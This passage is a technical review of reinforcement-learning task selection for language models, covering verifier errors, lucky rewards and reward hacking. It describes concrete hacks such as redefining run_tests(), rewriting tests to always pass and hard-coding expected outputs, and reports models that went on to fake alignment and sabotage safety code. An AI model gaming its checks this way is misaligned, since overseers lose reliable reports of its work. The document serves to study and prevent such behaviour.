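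Mao and colleagues instead reward tool use, to stop the policy from abandoning its tools. They run the model on each question 16 times without tools and, if at most eight answers are right, eight more times with tools. Successful tool use gets a bonus of 0.5 if tools clearly helped on that question, 0.2 if they helped once, and nothing on 9,980 questions that the model mostly solves without them. A version that gave a 0.2 bonus on every question did worse on all nine benchmarks, by up to 18 points, and performed more pointless operations, such as redisplaying an unchanged image. This is good evidence for tying the bonus to need, but it does not show how much the easy questions contributed, because the team did not report a run without them.

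### Pairs that differ only in need

A trainer could also build pairs of tasks that differ only in whether they need the skill. For example, the policy might get the question about an obscure local election once on its own and once with a paragraph that contains the result. The question's topic, wording and style wouldn't indicate whether to search, so the policy would have to check what information it already has. Training on pairs would still require a penalty for searching or a reward for deciding correctly whether to search, since otherwise the policy could earn full reward by searching on both versions.

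No published experiment appears to have trained a policy this way by reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues used pairs only for testing, and their pairs differed in the cue but not in whether the tool was needed. The nearest training result is about deciding whether to give up. Lv and colleagues found that models trained only on solvable tasks almost never reported that a task was impossible. They altered some successful examples so that a vital tool failed beyond repair, and trained a model to imitate a refusal in those cases. Training on these and other altered examples raised correct refusals from 0.2% to 99.6%. The model also became more accurate on solvable tasks with unfamiliar tool descriptions, so it had not learned to refuse everything. But it learned by imitating correct responses, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning would have to find the easier strategy by trying it.

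## What happens when hard tasks can be rewarded without the skill?

A baseline filter keeps the tasks on which the shortcut mostly fails. This may not be enough on very hard tasks, because a shortcut that rarely works can still produce most of the reward if the intended skill works even less often.

Suppose 5% of the policy's rollouts on a task are lucky successes, meaning that they earn the reward although their reasoning does not support the answer. If another 60% solve the task properly, luck supplies 5 of every 65 rewards, or 8%. If only 1% solve it properly, luck supplies 5 of every 6, or 83%. In general, if a share l of all rollouts succeed by luck and a share s by skill, then

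luck's share of the rewards = l / (l + s).

| Rollouts that solve the task properly | Luck's share if 5% of rollouts are lucky | Luck's share if 0.5% are lucky |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 9% |
| 1% | 83% | 33% |

*Kimi k1.5* removes questions that a model can guess without reasoning, which moves the retained set towards the right-hand column. Removing questions because they are easy moves the set down the table. When a filter does both, a larger share of the rewards can come from luck than before.

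Which behaviour training strengthens depends on how often each strategy works when the policy tries it. This share doesn't determine the outcome, because a strategy that the policy tries often also collects many failures. Suppose the policy guesses in half its rollouts and derives the answer in the other half, and guesses are right 10% of the time. Derivation succeeds 90% of the time on one problem and 2% of the time on a harder one. In a large group under GRPO, the average advantage of a guess is −0.8 on the first problem and about +0.17 on the harder one. About five of the harder problems therefore offset one easier problem, and if the retained set has more than that for each easier problem, training reinforces guessing overall.

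### One lucky rollout in eight

GRPO magnifies the effect of luck when successes are rare. In *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) add up how far the eight advantages in a group move when one success is due to luck. By their formula, the total is about 3.5 if the group has four successes and 5.3 if the lucky rollout is the only success. Lucky successes are not unusual. They cite measurements in which between 3.5% and 51.8% of correct answers, depending on the model and benchmark, came with faulty reasoning.

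Their remedy, S-GRPO, multiplies all the advantages in a group by a weight that depends on how many rewards the trainer assumes to be wrong. If the trainer assumes 10%, a group with four successes in eight gets a weight of 0.8 and a group with one success gets 0.42. At 15%, the group with one success gets zero. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 56.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.5% under plain GRPO, and 49.7% compared with 46.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. (These are averages over each run's three best checkpoints.)

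The weight reduces the influence of rare correct answers on hard problems, whether they come from skill or luck. *Learning from Hard Prompts* instead increases the advantage of these answers. Which approach is better presumably depends on where the tasks fall in the table above.

Shen and colleagues show two incoherent solutions from a model trained with plain GRPO and attribute the incoherence to lucky rewards during training. Both solutions end in wrong answers and would not have earned a reward, so this explanation is the team's inference. One problem says that a fifth-degree polynomial equals n/(n² − 1) at n = 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and asks for its value at 8. The model wrote a nonsensical formula and answered 8/63, which is the value of n/(n² − 1) at 8, instead of the correct 3/56.

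The solution that the paper presents as the good one may be a better example of a lucky success. The model trained with S-GRPO sets up a sensible auxiliary polynomial but falsely assumes that its leading coefficient is 1. The appendix nevertheless gives the solution's final answer as 3/56, while the main text gives 5767/63. If the appendix is right, an outcome reward would have given full credit to a solution with a mistaken step.

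### When the verifier makes mistakes

Luck produces a right answer for bad reasons. A verifier can also accept a wrong one. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct results it accepts, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of incorrect results it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the direction of learning depends on the difference,

J = TPR − FPR.

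The reason is simple. A correct rollout earns TPR on average and an incorrect one earns FPR, so the average advantage of correct rollouts is higher exactly when J is above zero. If b is the share of incorrect rollouts, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, Rad and colleagues derive

rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ) × b² × (1 − b)².

If a verifier accepts 70% of correct programs and 40% of incorrect ones, the difference between those rates, J, is 0.3, and the policy should still learn from it, but more slowly. When J is zero, the reward carries no information, and when J is negative, training makes the policy worse. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

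In theory a positive J affects only the speed of learning, but in practice training ends before the policy has caught up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports the scores from this experiment at J = 0.3. The model reached 20.8% with clean rewards, 16.0% when most errors were rejections of correct programs, and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones.

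J can also be high on a task where luck earns most of the rewards. In the example where 1% of rollouts solve the task properly and 5% are lucky, 5 of every 99 rollouts without a proper solution earn a reward. If those count as verifier errors, J is about 0.95. The formula assumes that the policy can produce proper solutions more often, but on a very hard task the policy may only be able to make honest attempts more often, and most of those fail.

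### Errors that the policy can trigger

The formula is also misleading if the error rates change during training, as they do when an error depends on something the policy can learn to produce. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong answer that contains a certain word. If 1% of wrong answers contain it at first, J starts at 0.99. Those answers earn rewards, so training makes the word more common. Once 90% of wrong answers contain it, J is down to 0.1.

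The policy can't learn to exploit random reward errors, because nothing it does makes them more likely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the verifier accepted any response containing the trigger "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy never adopted a trigger that worked only half the time. In these arithmetic tasks, the damage tracked the advantage a trigger gave multiplied by how often the policy produced it at the start.

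Language models used as verifiers have such triggers even when no one plants them. One judge tended to approve responses that merely started like reasoning, and a policy trained against it ended up writing "Thought Process:" and little else in 94% of its outputs.

The tolerance for random errors has limits too. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. Of the 46 training studies in the survey, 44 used a Qwen model, so the general pattern is less well established than the number of studies suggests.

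### A test suite with holes

In the ordinary case, which falls between random noise and a planted trigger, a few weak tests accept the same wrong program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how this affects training, with the main predictions registered in advance. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 short Python tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang ran the comparison with five random seeds, training for 400 steps each time.

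The copy with the weak tests received 8.4 points more reward in training. On new tasks, scored with the larger test sets, it was only 0.2 points behind, and the analysis showed that the gap was probably below 0.75 points. Most of the extra reward therefore didn't reflect greater skill, but the weak tests did little harm to performance on new tasks.

Zhang also looked at why the policy did not exploit the weak tests further. The share of rewards going to programs that failed the larger test set was about 15% at the start and stayed there. The untrained model already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs. Where a wrong program and a right one appeared in the same group, both earned the same reward, so the comparison between them taught nothing. But in about 12% of the groups with any success, every success was a program that failed the larger set, and all the encouragement went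 to those. (Some of these programs were acceptable, since the larger test set has faults of its own. Zhang's audit classed about half as genuinely wrong.)

The models were small and the runs were short, and the mistakes looked like real attempts to solve the tasks. A larger policy might find a general way to satisfy weak tests, which would turn many separate errors into one trigger.

The most useful result for a trainer choosing tasks is that a quick check before training predicted which tasks would produce more false rewards. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty, so the check detected more than difficulty. However, it requires a second, better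 set of tests, and a trainer who has one might simply use it for the reward.

### Does difficulty raise reward hacking?

Reward hacking means earning the reward by exploiting the verifier instead of doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that reward hacking grows with task difficulty. In its tasks, a model reads descriptions of some trains and must write a rule that explains which ones go east. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is that trains with a red car go east. The model can also write that train0 goes east and train1 goes west. A verifier that applies the output to the same trains accepts both answers.

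The detection test runs the same output again after renaming the trains and cars but leaving their colours and other properties alone. A real rule still works, but the list fails because there is no longer a train0. The test needs only the model's final output, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. It also catches lists written as rules, such as "a train goes east if it has car0_1 or car10_1".

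Helff and colleagues found about 40 such shortcuts in the easier half of the benchmark and 458 in the harder half. GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of them, but without it the count still rises from 4 to 128. The next table covers the models with the most informative results. Each level has 250 tasks, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Model | Level | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as a share of unsolved tasks |
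|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | Easy | 74% | 37 | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | Medium | 12% | 147 | 67% |
| GPT-5 nano | Hard | 3% | 184 | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Medium | 74% | 23 | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Hard | 44% | 59 | 42% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Medium | 50% | 14 | 11% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Hard | 23% | 18 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 77% | 3 | 5% |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 50% | 1 | 1% |

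Much of the increase in shortcuts comes from the models leaving more tasks unsolved. Among unsolved tasks, the rate of shortcuts rises modestly for two of the models and falls slightly for the others. Failure alone doesn't produce shortcuts, since GPT-5 mini at low effort solved only 8% of the hard tasks and took no shortcuts.

Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, since none of the models trained without it took shortcuts. But two of the three OLMo models trained with it also took no shortcuts, and OpenAI is only presumed to have trained its models this way. Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the same tasks, one with the ordinary verifier and one with the renaming test as its verifier. In the first copy, the scores under the two verifiers diverged after about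 250 steps, and by step 500 the ordinary score was about 3.5 points out of 10 higher than the model's real rules justified. No gap appeared in the copy trained with the renaming test. Since the tasks were equally hard in both runs, the gap came from the loophole in the ordinary verifier.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) report a contrary result in *Countdown-Code*. They trained models on an arithmetic game where the goal is to reach a target number. The models submit both a solution file and the file that tests it, so they can earn the reward by rewriting the test to always pass. The team then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems with a few visible tests, and measured what share of the passing solutions cheated, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The share was 17% to 41% on HumanEval, a set of fairly simple problems, and 10% to 14% on harder LeetCode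 problems.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that cheating is harder to carry out on harder problems. The fall in cheating rates is more striking than it looks, because the rates count only solutions that passed the visible tests, and honest passes should also be scarcer on hard problems. But the two benchmarks differ in more than difficulty. Comparing them also varies the test tasks, as the train puzzles do, whereas a filter changes the training tasks.

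Earlier training strongly affected whether a model learned to cheat. Of eight models trained directly on the game with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. Two of the six then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one reached a cheating rate of 96%. Their rate of honest solutions fell as they cheated more, so they were also cheating on problems they had been able to solve.

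### Are overstretched models pushed into hacking?

A forum post titled *We need to RL less* argues that choosing very hard tasks causes the problem. Developers look for tasks that a model usually fails, because these teach it the most. The post argues that a model training at the limit of its ability cannot spare effort for anything that doesn't raise its score, so it loses its other good habits. It quotes another writer's account of Anthropic research in which something resembling desperation appears in a model's internal activity as its tests keep failing, and makes hacking more likely. The post proposes training on tasks that the model passes about once in four tries.

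Some of the evidence fits the idea that models turn to shortcuts when they cannot solve a task honestly. In the train puzzles, models used shortcuts mainly where they could not find a rule. The stronger model in *Countdown-Code* occasionally cheated when it failed to find a solution. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that first failed to overwrite its evaluator, gave up, and later succeeded, and they report that this happens most readily when honest rewards are scarce.

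However, models in *Countdown-Code* later cheated where they didn't need to, and the OLMo model trained on equally hard puzzles did not cheat when the verifier had no loophole. The proposed easier tasks also seem to reduce the incentive to cheat too little. If a hack always works and the policy solves a task honestly with probability s, a hack earns 1 − s more than an honest attempt on average. That difference is 0.985 for a task solved 1.5% of the time and 0.75 for one solved 25% of the time, so the easier tasks remove only about a quarter of the incentive. They may still help by delaying the discovery of the hack, since training reinforces honest successes until the first hack occurs.

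A commenter on the post asked whether anyone had compared training on tasks with success rates of about 25% and 1.5%. To test the argument, an experiment would have to make this comparison with the same loophole in both sets of tasks and count the hacks. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Learning to hack rewards may also affect how a model behaves outside the training tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude models that had learned to hack programming tasks later cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety-related code and pretended to share their trainers' aims in unrelated settings. Khalifa and colleagues cite this as evidence that reward hacking can be a precursor to broader misalignment.

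### Dropping tasks that an agent can cheat

One remedy is to treat cheating as another baseline strategy and discard the tasks on which it works. The Reflection Team did this for Beam's terminal tasks. They ran the script that does nothing, which had to score zero, and one containing the reference solution, which had to score full marks in all five attempts. These checks show only that the verifier scores one wrong result and one right result correctly, but they require almost no resources.

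For the harder check, the team gave an adversarial agent a catalogue of known reward hacks and told it to earn full marks with an incorrect or incomplete solution. They dropped every task where it succeeded. For software tasks, a similar agent listed what the task description required before it saw the hidden tests, then tried to write programs that violated a requirement and still passed. It could use only information available to the policy, so the team did not reject tasks for loopholes the policy could not have found.

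The team also discarded tasks that a strong model failed on every attempt. This removes impossible tasks, where a model can earn reward only by hacking, but it also removes some that are just very hard.

An adversarial agent makes far fewer attempts than the policy will during training. Beam's training produced over 100 million rollouts, so an exploit found once in 100,000 attempts could appear about a thousand times, and the policy can learn from each one. The team therefore also had a judge examine rollouts that passed the tests. Rollouts flagged as hacks received the same reward as failed attempts of equal length.

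How good the judge has to be depends on the difficulty of the task. If a hack always passes the tests and the judge catches a share d of hacks, a hack earns 1 − d on average. An honest attempt earns s, ignoring false alarms. Honest attempts therefore pay better only if

d > 1 − s.

The judge must catch more than 40% of hacks on a task that the policy solves honestly 60% of the time, and more than 99% on a task it solves honestly 1% of the time. Training on a harder retained set therefore requires a better judge, even if difficulty doesn't affect how readily a policy starts to hack.

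### Dropping suspect rollouts

Another option is to keep the task and discard only the suspect rollouts. A benchmark cited by Khalifa and colleagues compared this with penalising those rollouts. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems and told it in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution. The model could define its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one. Before training, it tried this in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without a remedy, it discovered the trick within about 100 steps, and after training it hacked 79% of the time.

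With a perfect detector, discarding the hacks reduced the hacking rate to 0.9%, and cancelling their reward reduced it to about zero. In both cases, the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. Some hacking remained after discarding because some rollouts solved the problem correctly but also replaced the test function. The researchers didn't define these as hacks, so the rollouts kept their reward, and the model replaced the test function more often as training continued.

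The difference widened with imperfect detectors. A language model acting as judge was right only about half the time during training, mostly because it raised false alarms. Discarding the rollouts it flagged failed to prevent hacking in two of three runs, while penalising them still gave some protection. This makes sense under GRPO, because discarded hacks give no training signal while undetected hacks are still rewarded, so training only pushes the policy towards hacking. Penalising the detected hacks adds a push in the other direction. However, it also punishes legitimate solutions that are wrongly flagged. At equal detector accuracy, discarding lowered the share of problems solved by about two points less than penalising did.

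Penalties failed in one run for the reason the inequality above suggests. The detector was 90% accurate, a correct answer earned 3.5 and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.5. Hacks earned 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, more than an ordinary wrong answer. Correct answers were rare on these problems, so the alternative to a hack was usually a wrong answer. A larger penalty would have made hacks earn less than wrong answers, but it would also have increased the penalty for honest answers mistakenly flagged as hacks. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because each setting had only three runs, and their results differed widely.

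Discarding worked very well in *Countdown-Code*, which removed the cheating examples, 1.2% of the fine-tuning data, before reinforcement learning began. When the most susceptible model was then trained as before, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than under any of the penalties or warnings tried. This required an exact check of every example, but only once, on a fixed set of solutions.
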